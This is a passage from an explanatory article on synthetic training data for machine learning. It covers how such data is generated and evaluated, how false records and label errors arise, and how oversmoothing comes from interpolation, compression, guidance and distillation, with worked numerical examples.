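# Risks of synthetic training data: oversmoothing, distribution bias and deceptive outputs

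## What synthetic training data is and how it is made

Synthetic training data is produced by a model, a simulator or a fixed rule rather than recorded from real events. Developers use it to train machine learning models, either alone or alongside real data. Examples include a street image from a driving simulator, a patient record that a program composed to resemble a hospital's files, and a maths problem written by a chatbot. In 1987 engineers trained Navlab, an early self-driving vehicle, partly on 1,200 artificial road images. In 1993 the statistician Donald Rubin proposed creating artificial census responses so that a statistical office could publish detailed files without including any household's actual answers.

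Definitions of synthetic data vary. The World Economic Forum's *Synthetic Data* (2025) contrasts it with "organic" data, which people collect from real interactions and measurements. A report commissioned by the Royal Society defines it more narrowly, as data that a purpose-built algorithm produces for a particular data science task. Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026) adopt the narrower definition in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* and exclude routine cleaning, such as converting a column from hours to minutes, which creates no artificial data.

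### Features, labels and distributions

Many training datasets consist of records with two parts. The features are the model's input, such as the pixels of an X-ray. The label is the answer the model should learn to give, such as "fracture". When developers train a language model on plain text, the preceding words are the features and the next word is the label.

The real distribution, written P, is how often each kind of record occurs in the world. The synthetic distribution, Q, is how often each kind occurs in the output of the generator, the model or program that produces the synthetic data. If one in fifty X-rays at a clinic shows a fracture but only one in five hundred generated X-rays does, fractures are a tenth as common in Q as in P. The tail of a distribution is its rare or extreme part, such as a type of fracture that a radiologist sees once a year. Nobody can observe P directly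 because developers have only a sample of real records, and a generator fitted to a skewed sample tends to reproduce the skew.

### The main kinds of generator

A simulator computes records from rules about how a system works. Waymo, the self-driving car company, built a virtual copy of San Francisco's streets to test its vehicles in conditions that are hard or unsafe to stage. The rules can be much simpler. In *Lens* (2026), a Microsoft team training an image generator drew text onto random backgrounds and varied the blur, colour, font, scale and rotation. Because the program already holds the text it drew, it can label each image correctly with no extra work. The realism of the rest depends on the rules. Cofone and colleagues point out that data simulated from the laws of gravity or the rules of a game can be reliable with hardly any collected data, while data built on a bad assumption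 can mislead even when it starts from real records.

Interpolation creates new records from existing ones, without a theory of the system. The program takes a real record *a*, finds a similar real record *b*, and places a new one at a random point on the line between them, given by *a* + λ(*b* − *a*) with λ between 0 and 1. For example, if *a* is a 60-year-old patient with a blood pressure of 150, *b* is a 70-year-old with 170, and λ is 0.3, the new patient is 63 and has a blood pressure of 156. People mostly use the method on tables in which one class is scarce, and they take both real records from that class so that the new record can have the same label. The best-known version is called SMOTE, short for synthetic minority over-sampling technique. Since each new record lies between two existing ones, the method tends to narrow the spread of the data.

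For images, signals and complicated tables, developers often fit a generative model to a real dataset and draw new records from it. Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch (2017), in *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*, did this with measurements from 17,000 intensive-care patients. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into records, and the discriminator classifies records as real or generated. Training adjusts the discriminator to classify more accurately and the generator to produce records that the discriminator misclassifies, until generated records are hard to tell from real ones. Hyland and colleagues also fed the desired label into both networks, so every generated record came with a label.

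For text, the generator is now usually a large pretrained language model, and the developer writes a prompt instead of fitting a model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-Instruct, an influential recipe of this kind. Its inventors gave a model 175 human-written tasks and repeatedly prompted it for new tasks, inputs and answers, which produced 52,000 examples. When a strong model generates data to train a second model, the first is called the teacher and the second the student. The student can later generate data for another round, and this loop can end in model collapse, the degradation of models trained on earlier models' output.

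Prompts give the developer considerable control over the data. In *It's All Training* (2026), researchers at the company PleIAs and several European universities generated questions from Wikipedia passages. For each question, a program randomly chose six properties, including its difficulty, its language and the type of user asking. The researchers designed a fifth of the questions to require a refusal, a correction or a hedge. If every question in the training data had a confident answer, the student would learn to answer everything.

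### Why developers use it

Language model developers most often cite a scarcity of human-written text as their reason for using synthetic data. Van Duijn and colleagues reproduce a 2024 projection that training sets will use up the stock of public human-written text around 2028. Most languages other than English already have a shortage. Paying people to write or label millions of examples is also slow and expensive. Hospitals and statistical offices hold detailed records that they are not allowed to share, and an artificial dataset with similar statistics lets outsiders do useful work. However, the World Economic Forum warns that a poorly made synthetic dataset can still leak information about real people. Synthetic data can also supply rare cases. For example, a carmaker can simulate near-collisions instead of waiting for enough of them to happen.

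These motives require different choices of Q. A statistical office wants Q to match P as closely as possible without copying anyone's record, while a carmaker wants Q to differ from P by including far more near-collisions than real traffic does. Whether a gap between the two distributions is a fault therefore depends on what the developer needs, and problems arise when nobody chose or noticed the gap.

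### Replacement and augmentation

Training on synthetic data alone is called replacement, and adding synthetic data to real data is called augmentation. The models in *It's All Training* are an example of replacement, since they trained only on generated text, about 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of it. Replacement refers only to the data a model receives directly, and these models still depended on real data indirectly. Human-written articles, 58,698 of them from Wikipedia, supplied the facts, and the questions were written by an adapted version of Google's Gemma, which had itself learned from earlier data.

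Augmentation is more common in large language models and is now done on a very large scale. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) report in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that the data firm DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for the Trinity models of the American company Arcee. About 6.5 trillion of these came from web pages that a model rewrote by turning them into questions and answers, giving them a more instructive tone or packing their information more tightly. The largest Trinity model trained on a total of 17 trillion synthetic and collected tokens. The synthetic share can also change during training. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model built around Korean, for which the developers generated 4.5 trillion tokens of a 19.7 trillion-token corpus. The synthetic share reached 64% in the later phases.

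Developers of image generators often pair real pictures with synthetic captions. An image generator learns from pictures paired with captions, and captions from the web are short, noisy and often about something other than what the picture shows. Developers now routinely discard them and have a model describe each picture, a practice that *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) calls standard in the industry. Microsoft trained Lens on 800 million images, all with captions written by GPT-4.1, which averaged 109 words. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used 168 million images from twelve public datasets. Seven of the datasets contain real images, three contain generated ones and two contain rendered text, but a model wrote all the captions.

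### Train on synthetic, test on real

The most direct way to judge a synthetic dataset is to train something on it and see how well that works in the world. Hyland and colleagues named this procedure "train on synthetic, test on real". It runs as follows:

1. Split the real records into a training part and a test part.
2. Fit the generator to the training part and produce a labelled synthetic dataset.
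3. Train a classifier on the synthetic dataset only.
4. Give the classifier the features from the test part, and compare its answers with the true labels.

To evaluate synthetic data, researchers can compare a classifier trained on it with the same kind of classifier trained on real records. On handwritten digits, Hyland and colleagues measured 97.5% accuracy after synthetic training and 99.1% after real training. They also tried the reverse, training on real digits and testing on synthetic ones, and got 98.8%, but they trusted that number less. If a generator draws one perfect 7 over and over, a classifier trained on real digits will recognise it every time, so the dataset will get a perfect score on the reverse test even though it is nearly useless for training.

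The procedure is still in regular use. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained classifiers on pictures from thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025, then tested them on real photographs. The pictures covered 200 categories from ImageNet, a standard photo collection, and the baseline was a classifier trained on real photographs.

The test requires another training run after every change to the generator, so it takes too much compute to use for sorting individual examples, as van Duijn and colleagues note. A low score on one task is also little help in identifying what is wrong with the data.

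### Density and coverage

A less demanding approach compares the synthetic records with the real ones directly. Naeem, Oh and colleagues proposed two metrics for this in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020). Density measures how tightly the synthetic examples cluster around real ones. Coverage is the share of real examples that have a synthetic one nearby.

"Nearby" needs a definition. Let $X_1, \dots, X_N$ be the real examples and $Y_1, \dots, Y_M$ the synthetic ones. Around each real example $X_i$, draw a ball $B_i$ that reaches exactly as far as its *k*-th nearest real neighbour. Where real examples crowd together the balls are small, and where they are sparse the balls are large. Then

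$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{Y_j \in B_i\}$$

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\text{at least one } Y_j \in B_i\}$$

where the symbol $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 if it does not. Density adds up how many balls each synthetic example falls into. Coverage asks only whether each ball contains anything.

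An example with five real values shows how the two numbers can diverge. The values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, which could be millimetres of rain on five days, with 10 as the tail. With *k* = 1, each ball reaches to the nearest other real value. Generator A produces 2.2, 2.4, 2.5, 2.6 and 2.8. Generator B produces 0.5, 2.5, 3.5, 9 and 17.

| Real value | Distance to nearest real value | Ball | Values from A inside | Values from B inside |
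|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 | none | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 | all five | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 to 4 | all five | 2.5 and 3.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 to 5 | none | 3.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 to 16 | none | 9 |

Generator A's five values score ten hits, a density of 10/5 = 2, but they reach only two of the five balls, a coverage of 0.4. Each value is plausible, but the set omits the dry days and the downpour. Generator B has a coverage of 1 and a density of 6/5 = 1.2, because its value of 17 falls outside every ball.

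Density has no upper limit, and higher is not always better. Its expected value is 1 when P and Q are identical, so a density of 2 with low coverage suggests that the generator produces too many samples in the dense middle of the real data. Coverage runs from 0 to 1 but depends on *k* and the sample sizes. With five real values, five synthetic ones and *k* = 1, even a perfect generator would cover only 5/9 of the balls on average, so A's 0.4 is better than it looks. For large samples of equal size, a perfect generator's expected coverage approaches 1 − 1/2ᵏ. Naeem and colleagues therefore recommend using 10,000 real and 10,000 synthetic examples with *k* = 5, which gives an expected coverage of about 0.97.

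Coverage can be misleading in the tail. The ball around the lone value 10 stretches from 4 to 16, so a synthetic value of 4.5 would count as covering it. For images, distances between raw pixels mean little, because shifting a picture by a single pixel can change them a great deal. Researchers therefore use a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers and measure distances between those lists, so the scores depend partly on the network. Naeem and colleagues found that networks trained on ordinary photographs gave less sensible results for handwritten digits and sound recordings than networks with random settings.

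### How it goes wrong

A synthetic dataset made in good faith can have three kinds of flaw. Its records can be wrong, with false facts, impossible combinations of values, or labels that do not fit the features. It can be oversmoothed, meaning that its examples vary too little and lie too close to the typical case. It can also have distribution bias, meaning that some groups or cases are missing, too rare or too frequent compared with P.

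Deliberate misuse takes two forms. In manipulation, someone alters a training dataset to change how the resulting model behaves. In fabrication, someone invents a dataset and presents it as real observations.

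## False and inconsistent records

A generated record can be wrong even if the dataset around it looks realistic. An image may not match its label. A table row can break a rule that links its columns, as when a hospital record has a discharge date before the admission date. A text can contain a false claim or contradict another record about the same person.

In *VisionFoundry*, Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated images with questions and answers to teach vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, to judge position and direction. The answer for one image was that a sailboat's bow pointed left, but the image generator drew it pointing right. Ambiguous words cause similar errors. Given only the class name "crane", the generator may draw a building site for a dataset about birds. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) describes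 such errors, which greatly harm classifiers trained on the images, and reduces them by giving the generator a real photograph of the class along with its name.

Synthetic text is often written to match a label chosen beforehand. In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) drew one to three labels at random, such as a negative opinion of the workload, and had a language model write a course review to match. If the model leaves out the workload, the review is still labeled as criticizing it.

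Contradictions between records matter most when several records describe one person. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) generates a series of notes for each patient and uses a simple program to check that events are in chronological order. Clinicians who read the notes found problems that a date check could not detect, including missing "red flag" symptoms (warning signs of serious illness).

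### Why generators break rules

Training teaches a generator which values are probable and makes its output resemble the real data overall, but it usually includes no rule against impossible records. Suppose a generator gets every admission date right and draws the length of stay from a bell curve with the hospital's true mean of three days and true standard deviation of two. About 7% of the synthetic patients will have a discharge recorded before their admission, even though the mean and standard deviation are correct.

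Exact equations are harder still. An order's subtotal must equal the unit price times the quantity, and a generator that draws the subtotal as a separate number will almost never get it right to the cent. Long, Xu and Brintrup (2025), in *Evaluating Inter-Column Logical Relationships in Synthetic Tabular Data Generation*, tested older and newer generators on an industrial dataset and found that they often broke time sequences, arithmetic relations and hierarchies, such as geographic ones. The same researchers suggest in *LLM-TabLogic* (2025) that this happens because developers mostly optimise these generators for machine learning tasks such as prediction, and a dataset can be useful for prediction even if it contains impossible rows.

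Language models have the same weakness because they write one word at a time. A wrong date can be nearly as probable as the right one and read just as well. Rules that span a whole record are especially easy to break. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, had open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters write sentences with parse trees, diagrams that link each word to the word it depends on. The links must form a single tree without loops. The researchers corrected the labels on about 2% of the links, but the structural repairs needed to make the trees valid came to about 28%.

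### Rule violations in tables

Zhao, Guan and Liu (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents*, measured how often generated tables break such rules, using four generators and seven public datasets. A language model proposed rules from the column descriptions and 100 sample rows, and a program tested each rule on all the real training rows. The researchers kept a rule only if at most 0.5% of the real rows it applied to broke it.

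| Type of rule | Example | Generated rows that broke at least one rule of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | Subtotal = unit price × quantity | 98.2% to 100% |
| Inequality | Delivery is no earlier than the order | 0% to 77.8% |
| Logical dependency | A ZIP code determines the state | 2.2% to 65.9% |

Each range shows the variation across datasets, using figures averaged over the four generators. Some of the figures are high because of the number of rules. The dataset with 77.8% had between 17 and 29 inequalities, and the average inequality failed in only 11.1% of rows. Choosing a better generator did not solve the problem. TabDDPM, which is based on the diffusion method common in image generation, had the lowest average rate of broken logical dependencies, at 3.1% of rows, but its rows were the furthest from satisfying the inequalities.

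When nearly every row breaks an equation, discarding the bad rows leaves almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues repaired the rows instead. Their program replaced forbidden categories with allowed ones, recalculated one column of each equation from the others, and then changed the remaining numbers as little as possible to satisfy the inequalities. Reversing the last two steps left broken inequalities in 24 of 36 trials on a basketball dataset.

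After repair, no row broke any rule that the program could check. Zhao and colleagues then trained models on the synthetic rows and tested them on real ones. Scores improved on four datasets and fell by at most 0.042 on the other three. The largest gain was on steel data, from 0.486 to 0.976, where 1 is a perfect score. Repair does not fix violations of rules that the language model failed to propose, and a repaired row can still be false.

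### Random and systematic label errors

A wrong label is harder to find than a row with impossible values because it usually breaks no rule. The damage depends on how the errors are distributed. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) defines random error as variation in labels that has no particular direction. Systematic error is consistent and predictable, for example when a language model always gives higher scores than human annotators.

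Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection*, calculated the effect of each for a linear model, which predicts a label as a weighted sum of features. Let $\theta^\star$ be the true weights. The real labels $y_r$ and the synthetic labels $y_s$ are

$$y_r = X_r\theta^\star + \varepsilon_r, \qquad y_s = X_s\theta^\star + d_s + \varepsilon_s$$

Each row of $X_r$ or $X_s$ holds the features of one record. The terms $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_s$ are random noise with an average of zero, and $d_s$ is the systematic error in the synthetic labels. The model fits its weights to all the records together by least squares. Its risk, the expected squared error of its predictions compared with the true average label, has two parts:

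$$\text{risk} = \underbrace{(A^{-1}u)^\top Q\,(A^{-1}u)}_{\text{from systematic error}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{tr}(Q A^{-1} N A^{-1})}_{\text{from random noise}}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $A = X_r^\top X_r + X_s^\top X_s$ is the total information in the inputs, which grows as records are added.
- $u = X_s^\top d_s$ is the sum of the systematic errors, weighted by the features. Errors that lean the same way accumulate in it.
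- $N$ is the corresponding total for the variance of the random noise.
- $Q$ describes which combinations of features occur in the cases where people will use the model.

If the developer keeps adding similar records, $A$, $u$ and $N$ all grow in proportion to the number of records. The noise part, which comes from random errors, scales as $N/A^2$, so it shrinks towards zero. The systematic part, which comes from a shared bias, scales as $u^2/A^2$, so adding more data does not remove it.

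### A worked example

The simplest case is estimating a mean. Suppose a researcher has $n$ real values with a standard deviation of 1 and adds $m$ independent synthetic values with the same spread, all shifted by a bias $b$. The formula becomes

$$\text{mean squared error} = \left(\frac{mb}{n+m}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{n+m}$$

With 100 real values and no synthetic ones, the error is 1/100 = 0.01. The table shows what happens after adding 900 synthetic values.

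| Fault in the 900 synthetic values | Part from bias | Part from noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Extra random error, standard deviation 0.2 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Shared bias of 0.05 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 |
| Shared bias of 0.105 | 0.0089 | 0.0010 | 0.0099 |
| Shared bias of 0.2 | 0.0324 | 0.0010 | 0.0334 |

A random error of 0.2 makes almost no difference, but an error of that size shared by all the synthetic values more than triples the original error. A shared bias of about 0.105, roughly a tenth of the natural spread of the data, is enough to cancel the benefit of 900 extra values.

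A smaller amount of biased data can still help. With a bias of 0.2, the formula gives the lowest error at about 14 synthetic values, though the error falls only slightly, from 0.0100 to 0.0094. With a bias below about 0.07, each additional synthetic value reduces the error toward $b^2$, but never below it.

It is generous to assume that the synthetic values are independent. If a generator learned only from the same 100 real values, its output would centre on their average, including any error in it. Pooling the real and synthetic values would then give an error of about 0.011, slightly worse than using the real values alone.

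Real data is also needed to detect the bias. A true mean of 5 with a bias of 0.2 produces the same synthetic values as a true mean of 5.2 with no bias. Ba and colleagues prove more generally that when the real records provide no information about some combination of features, synthetic labels alone cannot separate the true pattern from systematic error.

They also tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They used 3,000 photographs with their true labels and up to 24,000 more labelled by another model, so only the labels were synthetic. When the labelling model was 88.9% accurate, the best mix had eight machine-labelled photographs for each one with a true label, the highest ratio they tried. At 83.6% accuracy, the best mix had 0.95 machine-labelled photographs for each one with a true label. A selection rule that considered only the images and ignored label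 errors chose all 24,000 every time.

### What wrong labels cost a classifier

Wrong category labels cannot cancel out the way high and low numerical values can. If the wrong labels are scattered, the right label is still usually the most common one for each type of input, but if they all fall on one alternative, the model learns that specific mistake.

Khan and Misri (2026) compared the two patterns in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. Their classifier reads a message, such as a support ticket, and picks one of several named options. A language model wrote 2,818 training messages with labels, and the researchers replaced some of the labels with wrong ones before training.

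| Labels replaced | Replacement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 86.9% |
| About 10% | Another option at random | 86.7% |
| About 20% | Another option at random | 83.5% |
| About 40% | Another option at random | 78.1% |
| About 20% | The option most easily confused with the right one | 79.4% |

Replacing a fifth of the labels lowered performance by 3.4 points when the errors were random and by 7.4 when they were systematic. Khan and Misri estimate that the randomly corrupted set was as useful as about 1,100 clean rows, and the systematically corrupted set as useful as about 455. These figures are rough because they trained on each corrupted version only once, and the 0.2-point drop at 10% is too small to distinguish from chance. They also used the test messages to identify the confusable options, which may exaggerate the effect of systematic errors.

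Language models' actual errors seem to fall between the two patterns. Khan and Misri had a model from a different family label the 1,065 test messages, and it disagreed with the original labels on 3.5% of them. On the questions with named options, it disagreed 33 times. Between 11 and 18 of those answers were the easily confused option, depending on how the researchers identified it, compared with about 9 expected by chance.

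Errors in other tasks are more clearly one-sided. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik, 2026) examines labels that language models gave to names and other entities in text. On OntoNotes, a standard dataset, the labels scored between 60.7 and 70.8 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and invented entities. On BC5CDR, a dataset with only two types of entity, most of the errors were missed mentions. Such labels give a student model a consistent training signal to skip those entities.

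### Filtering with a verifier

Developers often check generated records with a verifier, a second model or program that accepts or rejects each one. In VisionFoundry, a language model writes the question, answer and image prompt, and an image generator draws the picture. The pipeline then turns the question and answer into a statement, such as "The red cube is to the left of the blue sphere", and Google's Gemini 3 Pro checks whether the picture matches it.

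Zhou and colleagues checked 140 generated examples by hand, including those the verifier had rejected, and found that 31 (22%) were wrong. The verifier had accepted 100 examples, 99 of them correct, and rejected 40, 10 of them correct. Filtering therefore reduced the error rate from 22% to 1% but discarded about 9% of the correct examples.

The effect on training was smaller. The researchers trained one model on 1,000 verified examples and another on 1,000 unfiltered ones. The first model scored higher on all five benchmarks they reported, by 0.3 to 2.6 points. On three of the five, the other model scored lower than it had before this training.

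Other audits have also found errors left after filtering. In *ANCHOR* (2026), which generates recordings of software completing tasks on a computer screen, human annotators confirmed 87 of 100 recordings that the verifier had accepted. *X-Coder* (2026) reports that 12.7% of the reference solutions were wrong in a hand check of 150 synthetic programming tasks, although the pipeline had already used two forms of verification. The expected outputs of the tests were wrong just as often, and 94% of those errors occurred because the pipeline left the expected outputs blank for one format of task. A simple rule could remove all the blank outputs. Systematic errors do more damage in training than random ones, but they can be easy to remove once someone has noticed the pattern.

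A verifier cannot catch mistakes that it shares with the generator. Khan and Misri's data had already passed a screening step in which the same language model labelled each message again without seeing the intended answer. This removes inconsistent labels, but if the model always mistakes one type of request for another, both passes will produce the same wrong label. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) describes a related problem with generated programs. Tests written by a model miss some errors and can also reject correct solutions that are complex or unusual, which reduces the variety of the data.

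Comparing a verifier's judgments with human labels shows how far to trust it. Aperstein and Apartsin had a language model score how well each review supported its labels. The model's agreement with human annotators was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was moderately reliable but still useful. Training on the worst-scoring reviews ruined performance on two collections of real student feedback, and filtering the reviews by score reduced the error in predicted sentiment on one of them.

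Ba and colleagues use real labels more directly, by estimating how training on each synthetic example would change a model's error on a small set of real ones. Their method then picks varied examples from among the most helpful. They applied it to 4,096 generated solutions to maths problems, only 65% of which had passed a correctness check, without giving it the results of that check. A model trained on 128 solutions chosen this way answered 87.3% of real test questions correctly, compared with 85.2% when the selection considered only the problems.

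## Oversmoothing: the loss of variation, fine detail and rare cases

A dataset can be oversmoothed even when every record in it is correct, and filtering out wrong records does not add the missing ones. Causes of oversmoothing include the model's training objective and the sampling settings a developer chooses.

### Predicting the average

Many models train by minimising squared error, the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. Take a group of patients who share the same age, weight and medical history but have different blood pressures $Y$. If a model gives all of them the same value $c$, its expected squared error is

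$$E[(Y-c)^2] = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + (E[Y]-c)^2$$

The model cannot change the first term. The second term is zero when $c$ equals the group's mean, so a well-trained model outputs that mean (the conditional mean), even if no patient has that value. Suppose half the group has a pressure of 110 and half has 150. Predicting 130 gives an average squared error of 400, while predicting 110 gives 800.

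A conditional mean is a good forecast but a poor synthetic patient. The law of total variance shows what goes missing. With $X$ standing for the predictors,

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(E[Y \mid X])}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{E[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X)]}_{\text{within groups}}$$

A dataset of conditional means keeps the differences between groups, which the predictors explain, but loses all variation within each group.

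For example, suppose blood pressure has a standard deviation of 15, and therefore a variance of 225, and the predictors explain 40% of that variance. The conditional means then have a variance of 90 and a standard deviation of 9.5. If both sets of values follow a bell curve, the tail shrinks much faster than the spread:

| | Real values | Conditional means |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 15 | 9.5 |
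| Patients at least 15 points above the mean | 15.9% | 5.7% |
| Patients at least 30 points above the mean | 2.3% | 0.08% |

In a file of 10,000 patients, the number at least 30 points above the mean falls from about 228 to about 8. The average blood pressure stays the same, so comparing means would not reveal the problem. The relationship between the predictors and blood pressure also becomes too strong. The best possible prediction has a correlation of 0.63 with the actual value in the real data, but 1 in the synthetic data, because each synthetic value is itself a prediction.

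The remedy is to sample around the mean. Adding a random amount with a standard deviation of 11.6 to each prediction would restore the full variance of 225.

### Detail lost in compression

Most current text-to-image generators rely on an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a picture into a much smaller set of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the picture from them. The generator produces the compressed version, and the decoder turns it into pixels. If the decoder cannot rebuild some kind of detail, every generated picture will lack it.

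*When Pretty Isn't Useful* measures this loss separately from the other causes. The researchers passed real photographs through the autoencoders of three generators, trained classifiers on the rebuilt photographs and tested them on untouched ones. They repeated the experiment with images filtered to keep only coarse patterns (low frequencies) or only fine detail (high frequencies).

| Training images | Accuracy on full images | Coarse patterns only | Fine detail only |
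|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 73.0% | 64.5% | 51.6% |
| Rebuilt by Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder | 70.5% | 63.1% | 37.6% |
| Rebuilt by SDXL's autoencoder | 69.7% | 62.8% | 37.1% |
| Rebuilt by Flux's autoencoder | 70.6% | 63.4% | 37.7% |

Accuracy fell by about 3 points on full images and about 14 points on fine detail. A classifier can recognise most objects from their overall shape and colour, so the full-image scores in the first column reflect little of the damage. Flux's autoencoder preserved fine detail no better than that of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which came out two years earlier. Accuracy would fall whether an autoencoder removed detail or replaced it with something unrealistic, so the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

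### Interpolating between records

How much SMOTE and similar methods narrow the data depends on how alike the two real records, *a* and *b*, are. If both have variance $\sigma^2$ and their correlation is $\rho$, a new record $s = (1-\lambda)a + \lambda b$, with λ spread evenly between 0 and 1, has the variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(s) = \sigma^2\left(E[(1-\lambda)^2] + E[\lambda^2] + 2\rho E[\lambda(1-\lambda)]\right) = \frac{2+\rho}{3}\,\sigma^2$$

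For independent records, ρ is zero and the new records keep two thirds of the variance, so a standard deviation of 15 would fall to about 12.2. When the two records are close neighbours with a correlation of 0.9, the new records keep 97% of the variance.

Blagus and Lusa (2013), in *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*, derived the two-thirds result and used simulations to check when it applies. They found that the independence assumption works for data with far more variables than records, such as measurements of thousands of genes in a few hundred patients, because a record's nearest neighbour is hardly more similar to it than any other record. The assumption fails for tables with few columns, where neighbours resemble each other, so interpolation removes less variance.

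The missing variance can mislead an analysis even though the mean is correct. Interpolated records increase the sample size and reduce the spread, so a statistical test comparing two classes overstates the evidence for a difference. The problem is worse for classifiers that label a case according to its nearest neighbours. For each variable, the expected squared difference between a new case and an independent real record is $2\sigma^2$, but between a new case and an interpolated record it is only $\tfrac{5}{3}\sigma^2$. Over hundreds of variables, this small difference adds up and determines which record is nearest. Blagus and Lusa simulated two nearly balanced classes, with 36 and 44 records and no real difference between them. With 300 variables, the record nearest to any test case was synthetic. Since SMOTE creates records only for the smaller class, the classifier assigned nearly every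 case to that class.

A study of heart rhythm disorders, *Supervised Machine Learning Based Noninvasive Prediction of Atrial Flutter Mechanism*, corrects the shrinkage by multiplying λ by 3/2. This restores the original variance but places a third of the new records beyond *b*, where there may be no real cases of that class.

### Guidance

Most text-to-image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture remains. Different starting noise gives different pictures, so these models do not simply output an average. However, developers usually add a technique called classifier-free guidance, which reduces the variety. At each step the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and then exaggerates the difference between them:

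$$\text{guided} = \text{unprompted} + \omega\,(\text{prompted} - \text{unprompted})$$

With the guidance weight ω at 1, the model uses the prompted prediction unchanged. Larger values produce sharper pictures that match the prompt more closely. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes the result as approximately a sample from a sharpened distribution, which in this notation is

$$p_\omega(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^{\omega}$$

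Here $p(x)$ is how common a picture $x$ is in general, and $p(c \mid x)$ is how well the prompt $c$ fits it. Raising the fit to a power ω above 1 makes weaker matches rarer relative to stronger ones. Suppose close portraits of foxes and pictures of distant foxes in long grass are equally common, but the prompt "a photo of a fox" fits the portraits three times as well. When ω is 1, distant foxes make up a quarter of the output. Their share falls to a tenth when ω is 2, and to about 0.03% when ω is 7.5, a usual setting for early versions of Stable Diffusion.

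*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) analyses when guidance reduces variety for a prompt that fits several kinds of picture. In the early steps, strong guidance pulls all the samples towards an average weighted by how common each kind is, which leaves few samples that can develop into the rarer kinds. The middle steps separate the samples into kinds, and guidance does little further harm. In the late steps, it draws pictures of the same kind closer together, which removes small differences. The theory assumes that each kind forms a bell-shaped cluster, but the paper's experiments with large diffusion models agreed with it. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports that two measures of diversity fell as the guidance weight rose from 3.5 to 7.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

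The effect on training is large. Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (*Fast and Useful*, 2026) generated 500 images for each of 100 ImageNet categories, trained classifiers on them and tested the classifiers on real photographs.

| Generator | Accuracy with usual guidance | Accuracy with low or no guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 30.0% | 49.8% |
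| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 21.1% | 44.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12.6% | 30.6% |
| FLUX.2-klein (full version) | 23.6% | 45.1% |
| Z-Image | 17.6% | 45.6% |

Guidance did most of its damage in the early steps, as Jin and colleagues' theory predicts. For FLUX.2-klein, full guidance caused a drop of 21.4 points, and guiding only the first 10 of 50 steps caused a drop of 17.5. Guiding only after step 20 caused no drop.

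### Fast and tuned generators

Developers often distil a diffusion model by training a second model to generate images in a few steps instead of dozens. The distilled model's images still look good, but they vary less. In the same test, the distilled version of FLUX.2-klein gave an accuracy of only 17.1%, and SD-Turbo, a distilled version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, gave 18.3%. Accuracy hardly changed when Bartkowiak and colleagues raised the number of FLUX.2-klein images from 100 to 1,281 per category.

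The researchers recovered most of the loss by correcting only the student's first step. They trained a small addition to the student so that its first prediction matched an intermediate stage of the original model run without guidance. The unchanged student then completed the image. Accuracy rose to 43.8% for FLUX.2-klein and 43.7% for SD-Turbo. The students could therefore still generate varied images if something else set the initial layout.

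Tuning for pleasing output is another suspected cause. Developers adjust generators towards pictures that people rate highly, and viewers may prefer a sharp, centred subject on a soft background even though few real photographs look like that. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* attributes the narrower output of newer generators to this focus on aesthetics, and its sample images show plain or blurred backgrounds. But the paper does not compare the same generator before and after tuning. Bartkowiak and colleagues compared FLUX.1-dev with SRPO, a version that had further training on human preferences. Training on SRPO's images gave an accuracy of 15.7%, compared with 12.6% for the original at the same guidance. This is only one model, but it shows that tuning does not always make the training data worse.

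### Newer generators, worse training data

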